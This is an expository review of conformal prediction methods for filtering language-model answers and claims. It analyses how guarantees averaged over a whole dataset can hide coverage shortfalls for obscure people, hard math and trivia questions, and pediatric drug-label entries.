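It is tempting to read 0.1 as a typical shortfall of 10 percentage points, but the measure mixes too much coverage with too little. For G groups it is

mean absolute group error = (1/G) × Σ | failure rate in group g − α |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the error doesn't show whether coverage is above or below the target. Suppose there are ten separate groups of equal size and the target is 90%. If coverage is 100% in five groups and 80% in the other five, average coverage is 90% and the mean absolute error is 0.1, although only half of the groups fall short of the target.

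A much larger shortfall in one group can also be hard to see in this measure. If coverage is 95% in nine groups and 45% in the tenth, the average is again 90%, and the mean absolute error is (9 × 5 + 45)/10 = 9 points. That's slightly lower than in the first case, although coverage in the tenth group is 45 points too low.

When groups are separate and equal in size, and their coverage averages exactly the target, the shortfalls and excesses cancel. The mean shortfall, counting groups above the target as zero, is then half the mean absolute error, so an error of 0.1 would correspond to a mean shortfall of 5 percentage points. Liu and Wu's groups overlap and differ in size, so 5 points is only a guide, but it is a better one than 10.

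The target also limits how far coverage can deviate from it. At 90%, coverage can exceed the target by at most 10 points, while at 50% it can be off by up to 50 points in either direction. The figure of 0.1 is the highest across a range of targets, scores and models, and a 50% guarantee would be of little use in a product. Liu and Wu say the method makes more sense at targets of 80% or above.

### Did the groups with few recorded facts do worse?

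Liu and Wu list the groups in which adding group information helped most and least, for the agreement score and a 90% target. They tested two methods without group information, the ordinary single threshold and a regression that predicts a threshold for each biography from the scores of its claims. Because biographies differ in length, Liu and Wu first stretch or shrink each list of scores to 25 numbers. The errors below are absolute, in percentage points.

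| Model and method | Group | Error without group information | Error with group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, single threshold | Under 25 properties, North America | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2, single threshold | Under 25 properties, on IMDb | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2, single threshold | At least 100 properties | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral, single threshold | Under 25 properties, on IMDb | 2.8 | 1.1 |
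| Mistral, single threshold | At least 100 properties, Europe/Middle East | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2, regression | Under 25 properties | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral, regression | Under 25 properties | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral, regression | Under 25 properties, North America | 8.0 | 1.4 |

These results are weak evidence that the single threshold has a coverage gap for obscure people. The errors are a few points at most, and people with many recorded properties appear in the lists at least as often as people with few. Chance alone would give an average absolute error of about 2.6 points in a group of 85 people whose true coverage is exactly 90%. Liu and Wu found no consistent pattern in which groups gained most from the correction, except that most of them involve the number of properties.

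The regression gives a much clearer result. For both models, the five groups that gained most all had fewer than 25 properties, and their errors averaged 5.8 points for Llama 2 and 7.3 for Mistral. Something about people with few recorded facts evidently makes the regression less accurate.

The published error has no sign, so an error of 6.6 points at a 90% target could mean coverage of about 83% or about 97%. The lower figure would fit the page-view experiments. The higher one would mean that the filter is deleting too much about obscure people, which theory also allows.

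A few examples in the paper hint that the single threshold was too strict for famous people. With it, Llama 2's biography of the actor Henry Cavill kept one claim, that he was born in Jersey, while the group-aware version kept four. The group-aware version also kept more claims about Amy Winehouse and H. G. Wells. This fits a lower threshold for famous people, and if the single threshold was too strict for them, it could have been too lenient on others. But Liu and Wu chose these examples to illustrate how a group-aware method can keep more text, so the examples can't establish whether coverage is higher or lower for little-known people.

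### The same score can mean different things

The study separately examined whether the scores of individual claims can serve as probabilities. If a system gives a thousand claims a probability of 0.8, about 800 of them should be true. This property, called calibration, differs from coverage, which concerns whether a whole filtered biography meets its target. A calibration error doesn't imply a coverage shortfall of the same size.

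Liu and Wu first adjusted the agreement score with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from raw scores to the observed frequency of true claims. For Llama 2, the root-mean-square gap between the adjusted probability and that frequency was then about 1.5 percentage points over the whole dataset (a mean squared gap of 0.00022). For Europeans and Middle Easterners with fewer than 25 properties, it was about 24 points (0.058). Letting the curve take account of the groups reduced this to about 8 points. For both models and both kinds of adjustment tested, the five groups that gained most from a group-aware version all consisted of people with fewer than 25 properties.

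These results are less noisy than the coverage figures because they rest on thousands of claims per group. They show that the same level of agreement means something different for people with few recorded facts. This may also explain why the regression did poorly for those people. It learns how scores relate to the required threshold from the whole dataset, so it will predict the wrong threshold wherever that relationship is different.

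But they don't show that agreement is worse at separating true claims from false ones about obscure people. Suppose that all the samples agree on 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, whoever the subject is. If 80% of the claims about a famous person are true, a claim that all the samples agree on has a 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04) = 92% probability of being true. If only 40% of the claims about an obscure person are true, that probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12) = 67%. A single curve would be badly wrong for at least one of them, even though agreement separates true claims from false ones equally well for both.

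### How far group information helped

Liu and Wu added group information to both conformal methods. For the single threshold, they started with the same value for everyone and found the group with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by group size. They replaced the threshold for everyone in that group with one calibrated on that group alone, and repeated the process until the errors stopped improving. Because the groups overlap, a later correction can partly undo an earlier one. For the regression, they added the attributes as extra inputs.

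Both versions reduced the mean absolute error across groups, for both models and all three scores. Among the five groups that gained most, the average error with the single threshold fell from 3.3 to 1.8 points for Llama 2 and from 3.6 to 2.1 for Mistral. With the regression, it fell from 5.8 to 1.9 for Llama 2 and from 7.3 to 1.7 for Mistral. Each set is the best five of 77 groups, selected after the fact, so a typical group gained less. In the five groups that gained least in each comparison, the errors grew by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average.

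Overall, the methods with and without group information kept about the same number of claims per biography, and about the same share of biographies had at least one claim left. This is consistent with the correction keeping more text for some groups and less for others, but Liu and Wu don't report retention separately for obscure people, so their results can't confirm the trade-off that Cherian's team found.

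Liu and Wu repeated the experiment on 683 people from FActScore, using 546 biographies for calibration and 137 for testing. With this smaller dataset, group information made very little difference to the errors across groups, and even average coverage strayed further from the target. They suspect that the dataset was too small, and the group sizes support this. A group with 5% of the people has about 27 biographies for calibration and seven for testing, so a single failure in testing changes its measured coverage by 14 percentage points.

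## How far does coverage fall on the hardest questions?

Coverage falls much further on hard questions than in biographies of little-known people. When Ye and colleagues applied a single threshold with a 90% target to grade-school math problems, it covered only 56% of the hardest fifth. With a 70% target, it covered 10% of them. Average coverage was close to the target both times.

The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the researchers decided which of these problems were hard, and no person rated them for difficulty.

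### How the experiments define a hard question

Ye and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, answer each question up to 20 times. A second model, the verifier, gave every answer a loss between 0 and 1, where a low loss means the answer looks right. For the math problems, the verifier was a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. The answer set contains every answer whose loss is at or below the threshold. A higher threshold is therefore more lenient, whereas in a claim filter it is stricter.

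They worked out difficulty from the same losses and from disagreement among the answers:

| Data | Measure of difficulty | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A difficulty number built into the simulation | Ten of equal size |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Average loss of the first five answers | Five of equal size |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | The worse of two rankings: how much the answers disagree, and the highest loss among them | The hardest 7.5% and the rest |
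| Flickr8k (image captions) | Average loss of up to two captions | Five of equal size |

The measure of disagreement was entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more alternatives. A system can calculate all of these measures before anyone checks an answer.

The measure does pick out problems that the model is more likely to get wrong. If a system returns only the lowest-loss answer to each GSM8K problem, that answer is wrong for 13.5% of the problems in the worst group. It is wrong for only about 1% of the other problems, assuming the worst group is the hardest fifth.

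### Coverage under a single threshold

The table gives the results for the ordinary method. Worst-group coverage is the lowest coverage among the groups.

| Data | Target level | Average coverage | Worst-group coverage | Shortfall, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 32.6 points |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 14.9 points |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 18.3 points |
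| TriviaQA | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 20.7 points |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 15.1 points |
| GSM8K | 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 33.6 points |

On the image captions, with a 97% target, the single threshold covered 95.6% of images overall and 85.2% in the worst group. Reporting the lowest of several groups exaggerates the gap somewhat, but chance alone would not produce differences this large.

On TriviaQA, the hard questions are only 7.5% of the total, so they barely lower average coverage. At the 80% target, coverage of about 81% on the other questions is enough to bring the average to 80%. The error rate on the hard questions is about 1.7 times the permitted rate at all three targets, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 times for people with low page views in the experiment by Noh and colleagues.

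The worst group's error rate on GSM8K was close to the highest possible for a fifth of the problems. With a 90% coverage target, the α/w limit caps the error rate for a group of that size at 50%, and the worst group had 44%. Roughly nine out of ten failures fell in that group.

How the problems were grouped helps explain this. A math problem lands in the hardest fifth because its answers have high losses, and the threshold rejects answers with high losses, so this group collects the problems on which the threshold is most likely to fail. If teachers had sorted the problems by difficulty instead, some of the hardest would probably have had low losses, and the gap would probably have been smaller. The failures are real, but 56% is not an estimate of coverage on problems that people find hard.

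### Why one answer can cover more than five

On GSM8K at the 95% target, the single threshold kept an average of 4.73 of the five answers and covered 79.9% of the worst group. A simpler method that always returned one answer covered 86.5% of the worst group and 96.4% of all problems. It seems odd that the larger sets had lower coverage, since adding answers to a set can't remove a right answer from it.

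The explanation is that the threshold sometimes returns nothing. If any answer passes the threshold, the lowest-loss answer passes too, so every set that isn't empty contains the lowest-loss answer. When that answer is right and the set still fails, the set must be empty. Hence

share of empty sets ≥ coverage of the lowest-loss answer − coverage of the single threshold

At the 95% target, at least 1.3% of all problems and 6.7% of the worst group have empty sets. The share of all problems is at most 5.4%, because the threshold drops an average of 0.27 answers per problem and a set is empty only when all five of its answers are dropped (0.27/5 = 5.4%).

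Ye and colleagues confirm that their rule can return an empty set when no answer passes, but they don't report how often this happens. The calculation also assumes that the one-answer method picks the answer with the lowest loss. They describe it only as a "top-K" method, but its average coverage rises from 96.4% to 96.7% when it can choose from 20 answers instead of five. The extra answers would make no difference if it always took the first one.

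Empty sets become far more common at lower targets:

| Target level, GSM8K | Answers kept, out of five | Coverage, worst group | Empty sets, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.73 | 80% | at least 7% |
| 90% | 4.36 | 56% | at least 30% |
| 85% | 3.97 | 28% | at least 59% |
| 80% | 3.69 | 18% | at least 68% |
| 70% | 3.11 | 10% | at least 76% |

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the five answers to an easy problem have losses between 0.05 and 0.20, and the five answers to a hard one have losses between 0.65 and 0.80, with the right answer at 0.65. A threshold of 0.60 keeps all five answers to the easy problem, including any wrong ones, and none to the hard problem. The verifier ranked the right answer first on the hard problem, but its losses are not comparable across problems, so the threshold separates easy problems from hard ones more than it separates right answers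 from wrong ones.

Sampling more answers per problem doesn't help much. At the 90% target, with 20 answers instead of five, the single threshold kept 16.75 answers on average but still covered only 55.8% of the worst group.

Some TriviaQA questions also got empty sets. At the 70% target, the single threshold returned 0.90 answers per question on average, so at least 10% of questions got none. At a 55% target, the average was 0.62, so at least 38% got none.

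Most of the GSM8K gap comes from unanswered problems rather than misleading answers. A non-empty set can fail only if its lowest-loss answer is wrong, which happens on at most 13.5% of the worst group. At the 90% target, sets failed on 44% of that group, so empty sets account for at least 30 of those 44 percentage points.

Whether an empty set is as bad as a wrong answer depends on the use. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses conformal prediction to classify statements, treats an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to fit any of the classes. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to limit the probability that a model both answers and is wrong, so declining to answer does not count as an error. An empty set at least tells the user that the system has no answer. But a student who relies on a "90%" guarantee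 and gets no answer to a third of the hard problems has received less than the guarantee seems to offer.

A developer could raise coverage by returning the lowest-loss answer whenever the set would otherwise be empty. On GSM8K, this would bring coverage to at least 96.4% overall and 86.5% in the worst group. Users would see answers that had failed the threshold, though most of those answers would be right on these problems.

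### What a varying threshold recovers

Ye and colleagues fit a threshold that depends on difficulty, using the method of Gibbs and colleagues. For GSM8K, the threshold is a quadratic function of the average loss T:

threshold = b₀ + b₁T + b₂T²

Problems whose answers have high losses get a more lenient threshold. The table shows the version that returns every accepted answer and aims slightly above the target as a safety margin.

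| Data | Target level | Worst-group coverage, single | Worst-group coverage, varying | Answers kept, single | Answers kept, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 1.43 | 1.72 |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 56.7% | 74.6% | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 49.3% | 69.2% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79.9% | 88.8% | 4.73 | 4.59 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 56.4% | 88.5% | 4.36 | 2.34 |
| GSM8K | 80% | 18.5% | 73.2% | 3.69 | 1.82 |
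| Flickr8k | 97% | 85.2% | 95.2% | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The improvement is large everywhere, and on the math problems the answer sets also got shorter. On easy problems, one or two answers are enough, so a stricter threshold drops the unnecessary ones. On TriviaQA, the sets got somewhat longer.

Even with the varying threshold, coverage in the worst group was always below the target, by less than a percentage point in the best cases and by about 7 points on GSM8K at the 80% target.

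A version of the method that trims the answer set did worse on TriviaQA. It keeps the accepted answers, in the order the model produced them, up to the one with the lowest loss and drops the rest. The theorem applies to the full set, so dropping answers can break the guarantee. At the 80% target, average coverage fell to 76.2%, and worst-group coverage was 65.4%, about the same as with the single threshold.

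In the simulation, fitting a varying threshold without the exact conformal correction brought worst-group coverage to 84.3%, and adding the correction raised it to 88.7%. The researchers conclude that better fitting does not explain all of the gain. On real questions, however, the correction made almost no difference, so almost all the benefit came from letting the threshold vary. On TriviaQA at the 80% target, worst-group coverage was 76.3% with or without the correction. On GSM8K at the 95% target, it was 88.5% without the correction and at most half a percentage point higher with it.

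The choice of difficulty measure made a bigger difference. With a 70% target on TriviaQA, coverage in the worst group was 49.3% with the single threshold, 53.2% with a threshold that depended only on entropy, and 57.4% with one that depended only on the highest loss. Entropy alone therefore closed about a fifth of the gap to the target. The 69.2% in the table comes from a threshold fitted to the same two groups that the researchers used to test it, which they describe as the strongest setting they found. It shows what is possible when a developer knows the right groups, and coverage should be lower when the developer has to guess them.

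### When the right answer never appears

Questions without a single right answer among the samples explain some of the remaining shortfall, though not all of it.

The clearest case is captioning, where returning both captions for every image covered 97.8% of images overall and 95.6% of the worst group. That group therefore cannot reach the 97% target without more captions or a better model, and the varying threshold's 95.2% is close to the 95.6% maximum.

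TriviaQA probably has a similar limit. At the 80% target, three versions of the varying threshold all reached 76.3% in the worst group, even though one was more lenient and returned slightly more answers overall. They were probably already returning every right answer available. If so, about a quarter of the hard questions had no right answer among their samples. Missing answers would then account for about 4 points of the 15-point shortfall under the single threshold, and the threshold itself for about 11.

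On GSM8K with a 95% target, raising the average number of answers from 4.08 to 4.59 left worst-group coverage at 89%, which suggests a limit near that level. With an 80% target, worst-group coverage was 73%. Right answers were available for about 89% of that group, so missing answers can't explain the shortfall. The form of the guarantee may be one cause. With a quadratic threshold, the theorem guarantees average coverage over all problems, weighted by quadratic functions of the loss. It doesn't guarantee 80% in each fifth separately, and the curve may fit the hardest problems poorly. Part of the 7-point shortfall may also come from picking the lowest of five groups.

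Average coverage can also fall when no sampled answer matches the reference. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) defines matchability as the share of questions with at least one matching answer. He has a model rephrase each question in several ways, samples answers to each version, and groups answers with the same meaning. Across 78 evaluations with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, coverage averaged only 65%.

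Azizi then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the right answer would appear. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it marked as answerable. His theorem accounts for the classifier's mistakes. Let ρ be the share of questions marked answerable for which the right answer never appears. Coverage on the marked questions then lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With a 90% target and ρ = 0.15, the range is 75% to 85%.

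The 9-point difference understates the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, because the 65% average includes the questions marked answerable. It also shows that someone can predict part of the difficulty before the model writes anything, which Ye and colleagues' measures can't do.

Two other papers give ways to check whether a target is feasible. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* requires the target to be below the share of calibration prompts for which a correct answer appears. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates the lowest feasible error rate for a given number of samples and offers no guarantee below it. Both checks use the whole calibration set, so a developer using TriviaQA could confirm that an 80% target is feasible on average and not notice that it is probably infeasible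 for the hardest 7.5% of questions.

### Older evidence from set size and entropy

Before researchers sorted questions by difficulty, some sorted them by the size of the answer set, on the theory that questions the model is less sure about get larger sets. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used answers sampled from Llama-2-13b to questions from TriviaQA and from WebQuestions, which collects questions people had typed into a search engine. It reported coverage for the set size where coverage was lowest.

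On WebQuestions with a 65% target, a standard conformal method that used the model's own probabilities covered 65.1% of questions on average, but 46.7% in the worst group when questions were grouped by prediction-set size. The same study proposed a score that combines how often an answer recurs, how much the answers disagree, and how similar each answer is to the most common one. This score raised coverage in the worst group to 61.1%. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, coverage in the worst group was 75.7% with the standard method and 79.0% with the proposed score.

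Set size is a poor substitute for difficulty because the method determines it. A method that returns exactly one answer to every question has only one size group, so its worst-group coverage equals its average coverage. One of the simple baselines in the study does this, and both figures are 66.5%. It could have failed on every hard question, and these figures would not show it.

The measure is meant to show who is worst served, but it also seems to leave out questions that got an empty set. With a 55% target on TriviaQA, the new score covered 55.2% of questions on average but 84.1% in the worst size group. An average can't be lower than every group that goes into it, so some questions must be missing from the groups. The sets contained 0.66 answers on average, so at least 34% of questions got none. If the other 66% got one answer each and it was right 84% of the time, average coverage would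 be 0.66 × 0.84 = 55%, as reported.

Su and colleagues also found that the more the model's sampled answers disagreed, the more likely it was that none of them was right. This supports using disagreement as a sign of difficulty.

Older work on next-word prediction found the opposite pattern. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, studied a common way of generating text, in which a model chooses from the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. They ran OPT models, an early open family, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, sorted almost 246,000 predictions into ten groups by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and checked how often the set contained the real next word. The models were overconfident in all ten groups, most of all where entropy was lowest, and common function words caused much of the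 overconfidence.

This tested the models' raw probabilities. The researchers then calibrated each entropy group separately, so they did not measure the effect of a single conformal threshold. Missing the next word is also much less serious than giving a false answer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among a model's answers as proof that a question is easy. Grouping by entropy alone will class a question as easy if the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. The TriviaQA grouping reduces this problem somewhat by also using the verifier's loss.

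*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) applied conformal nucleus sampling to machine translation. Average coverage was about 99.5% in two tests, but when predictions were grouped by set size, the worst group's coverage was 33% in one test and 14% in the other. Only about 0.5% of all predictions failed, so each of these groups must have contained less than 1% of predictions.

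### Difficulty levels set by people

The MATH benchmark of competition problems has difficulty levels from 1 to 5, assigned independently of any model's answers. Two recent studies report results by level, but neither measures conformal coverage.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested three models on problems from all five levels. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8% across the 15 combinations of model and level. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, but a calibration set that mixes the levels will still contain problems with very different error rates, which is one of the conditions for a coverage gap.

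*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) checked answers with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. From level 1, the easiest, to level 5, the hardest, the average proportion of problems with a formal proof fell from 44% to 16%. Among problems with a proof, accuracy fell from 100% to 74%. The proportion without a proof grew faster than the error rate among those with one. This resembles the GSM8K results, where empty sets made up most of the failures, but the paper uses a different method, and its "coverage" means the share of problems that Lean could prove.

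*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) found that error rates stayed within the chosen limit both on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options per question. The study split each dataset into calibration and test halves, so the harder exam had its own threshold. This result follows from the ranking argument and does not rule out a gap, because a single threshold calibrated on a mixture of the two exams could still let errors exceed the limit on MMLU-Pro.

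## Do medical and legal questions show the same gap?

At least one medical task shows a large gap. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pick out drug names, conditions and side effects from drug labels. With a single threshold for all sections of the labels, 2.3% of the accepted entries were wrong overall, but 26% were wrong in the section on use in children.

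The evidence is weaker for written answers to medical questions, mainly because of the design of the experiments. A direct test needs one threshold calibrated on a mixture of fields, with coverage measured separately in each field. Two of the main experiments instead calibrated each field separately. By the ranking argument, every field then reaches its target coverage on average, however little the model knows about it, so good coverage in these experiments isn't evidence against a gap. None of the main experiments used legal questions.

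### Sixteen exam subjects with sixteen thresholds

*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that coverage holds in all 16 MMLU subjects tested. Four of these are medical (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine). This seems to be evidence against a gap between fields.

The researchers used LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. For each question, they averaged the model's probability for each of the four options over ten versions of the prompt. The answer set contained every option whose average probability reached a cut-off. They split each subject's questions in half at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this 100 times. With a 90% target, coverage was 91% on marketing, 93% on public relations, and 94% on both management and computer security.

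Each subject therefore had its own threshold, and the result confirms the theorem in all 16. It doesn't show what would happen to medical questions under a threshold shared with marketing questions.

The differences between subjects appear in the size of the answer sets instead:

| Subject | Options listed, 90% target | Options listed, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
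| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Professional accounting | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| All four options on a random 90% or 80% of questions | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last row shows a trivial procedure that ignores the question. On formal logic and college chemistry, the model's answer sets were no shorter than that procedure's, so its probabilities were almost no help in ruling out options. On professional medicine, the sets were only slightly shorter. The sets would contain the correct answer the promised 90% of the time in every subject, but in the medical subjects they usually list three or four of the four options.

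Within most subjects, coverage was also about the same for small prediction sets as for large ones. This is mildly reassuring about hard questions within a subject, but the results of Su and colleagues on trivia questions showed that set size is a poor measure of difficulty.

### Borrowing a threshold from another subject

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. When they set the threshold on high school computer science and applied it to business ethics, coverage was about 83%, 7 points below the target. Coverage deviated less from the target when they swapped thresholds among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

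The three biology-related subjects are similar in both accuracy and topic, so the experiment doesn't show which similarity protected them. Coverage under conformal prediction depends on how often the right option gets a very low probability, not on topic, and that rate could easily be similar for two unrelated subjects.

This test is still indirect, because the calibration set contained no questions from the subject under test. A mixed calibration set would probably give a smaller shortfall. If computer science and business ethics each supplied half of the questions, the threshold set on computer science would cover 86.5% overall (90% of computer science and 83% of business ethics), so the pooled threshold would have to be more lenient to reach 90%. If coverage rose equally in both subjects, business ethics would reach 86.5%, which would halve its shortfall from 7 points to 3.5.

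The 7-point figure is also uncertain. If business ethics had about 100 questions, the minimum for any subject, the choice of those questions alone gives its coverage a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the calibration questions add to this. The 100 random splits don't reduce the uncertainty much, because they reuse the same questions. The researchers also picked this pair out of 240 to illustrate a large difference. Their results make it plausible that some fields need more lenient thresholds than others, but are a weak basis for estimating a shortfall in medicine.

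### Health questions from four sources

Cherian and colleagues, who ran the page-view experiment on biographies, also tested their claim filter on medical answers. They used MedLFQA, a benchmark of health questions that call for long answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and the researchers labelled the claims automatically.

The questions come from four collections of very different sizes. The last two columns of the table follow from the counts and the α/w limit.

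| Source | Questions | Share | Lowest coverage that a 90% average allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,047 | 62.8% | 84% |
| K-QA | 1,077 | 22.2% | 55% |
| MedicationQA | 627 | 12.9% | 23% |
| LiveQA | 100 | 2.1% | 0% |

A filter could fail on three quarters of the questions in MedicationQA, or on every question in LiveQA, and still meet a 90% target over the whole benchmark. Nothing suggests that a real filter fails nearly this often.

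With the original scores, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues then worked out how a small change to the scoring formula would move the threshold, and used this to adjust the formula so that the filter kept more claims. Average retention rose to 39%.

In an example from the paper by Noh and colleagues, a model compares two drugs, amitriptyline and alprazolam, in 21 claims, of which 19 are true. The two false claims are that amitriptyline is not used for anxiety disorders and that confusion is not a typical side effect of the drugs. Both are easy to miss among the true ones. If a filter kept 24% of the 21 claims, the reader would see about five of them, and at 39% the reader would see about eight.

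The method was built to meet its guarantee, and it does so with retention of 24% or 39%. We cannot tell from either figure whether an ordinary filter with a single threshold would have fallen short on one of the four sources. The biographies showed that even a filter that deletes nearly everything can have a gap.

Because the scores followed the truth more closely here than on biographies, the gap might be smaller than it is for little-known people. But a score that works well on medical questions in general can still work poorly on questions about rarely used drugs.

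### Answers that draw on retrieved documents

Many medical systems search a library for relevant documents and have the model write its answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents Conformal-RAG, a claim filter for such systems, and tests it on MedLFQA with GPT-4o as the answering model.

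Its score for a claim c in answer to a question x uses the retrieved documents d₁, d₂ and so on:

score(c) = the largest value, over all documents d, of similarity(x, d) × similarity(c, d)

If every product is negative, the score is zero. A claim scores highly when it resembles a document that resembles the question. In an answer about how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail, the true claim that there is no exact waiting time was removed because it scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. A claim about advice from Britain's National Health Service on small amounts of alcohol scored 0.472 and was kept.

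Similarity is only a rough guide to truth. For instance, "take two tablets" and "take four tablets" would both resemble the same leaflet. As with any score, this weakness lowers retention but does not reduce average coverage.

Feng and colleagues divided MedLFQA into five parts and calibrated each part separately. They tried coverage targets from 60% to 95% and compared their filter with one that scores claims by the language model's own confidence. Both filters had coverage close to the target in every part. The confidence-based filter's coverage varied somewhat more, and on LiveQA it fell slightly below the target when the target was under 80%.

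Chance can explain the dip on LiveQA, which had only about 100 questions to split between calibration and testing. If 50 were used for testing, the measured coverage at an 80% target would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The dip also isn't evidence of a gap between fields, because LiveQA had its own threshold.

So the even coverage across sources again follows from the ranking argument. It does show that a developer who can recognise a question's source can keep coverage roughly equal across these five groups. Feng and colleagues gave their system the group labels when it answered, but a patient's question won't come with a benchmark label, so someone would have to build a classifier or choose groups that a system can recognise.

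With retrieval, far fewer claims had to be deleted to meet the guarantee. On the FActScore biographies, with an 85% target, Conformal-RAG deleted 8.9% of the claims, compared with 86.8% for the confidence-based filter. It also deleted fewer claims on the medical questions. But the guarantee holds only if the labels are right, and GPT-4o both answered the questions and labelled the claims, so it may have marked some of its own mistakes as correct.

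### One threshold for a whole drug label

The drug-label experiment comes closest to a direct test in medicine, though it tests extraction, which is a narrower task than answering questions. Shrestha and Kim used 1,000 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels from a collection of asthma drugs. GPT-4.1 listed the entities in eight standard sections. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each entry against the label from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as correct.

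Their procedure accepts entries above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. An entry's confidence is a kind of average of the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to the pieces of the word or phrase. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted entries that are wrong, rather than coverage.

The error rate is much lower when measured per entry than per whole output. GPT-4.1 found about 129 entries per label. If 2.3% of them are wrong, a typical label has about three errors. If the errors were independent, only about 5% of labels would have none. The other 95% would be failures under the standard of a claim filter that allows no false claims.

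Shrestha and Kim set a limit of 5% on the error rate. Since only 2.3% of all 110,664 checked entries were wrong, a single threshold for the whole label accepted everything. The error rate in each section under the single threshold is therefore the rate without any filter:

| Section of the label | Entries | Wrong, single threshold | Rejected, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 1.3% | 0% |
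| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | about 5% | 59.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | about 5% | 41.5% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 25.7% | 100% |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 0% |

(The two "about 5%" figures are estimates from the other sections and the total. The eighth section, on warnings, produced no valid entries.)

The error rate for pediatric use is five times the permitted rate, but this is not visible in the average because the section makes up only 1.8% of the entries. Even if all of those entries had been wrong, the overall error rate would have risen to only 3.6%, and the single threshold would still have accepted them.

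Some of the errors are mild. The average rating in the pediatric section was 2.52 out of 3, so the entries that missed the top rating must have averaged about 1.1, and a rating of 1 means "partially supported". GPT-5-mini may also have misrated some entries. Neither point is likely to explain the difference between 26% and 2%, unless GPT-5-mini rated this section far more harshly than the others.

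The pediatric section has both more errors and misleading confidence scores, two problems that a coverage figure alone can't separate. GPT-4.1 was underconfident in most sections but overconfident in this one, where its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. No threshold could bring the error rate down to 5%, so the procedure sent the whole section to human reviewers.

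In the drug interactions section, close to 5% of entries were wrong before any filtering. A separate threshold for this section rejected 59.8% of the entries, and 5.2% of the accepted ones were still wrong. Reviewers would have to check thousands of rejected entries without making the rest visibly more accurate, because confidence scores near the top of the scale hardly distinguished right entries from wrong ones. Fixing this section would require a better confidence score rather than a separate threshold.

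### Radiology reports

Shrestha and Kim repeated the experiment on 100 chest X-ray reports with two models, GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. An entry counted as correct only if it exactly matched the wording and category in physicians' existing annotations. About 20% of GPT-4.1's entries and 15% of Llama's were wrong before filtering.

With the error limit at 10%, a single threshold rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's entries and 19.6% of Llama's. Of the accepted entries, 12.4% and 13.0% were wrong, respectively, so even the average error rate exceeded the limit. The procedure picks the most lenient threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data, without allowing for chance, so the threshold will often do a little worse on new data.

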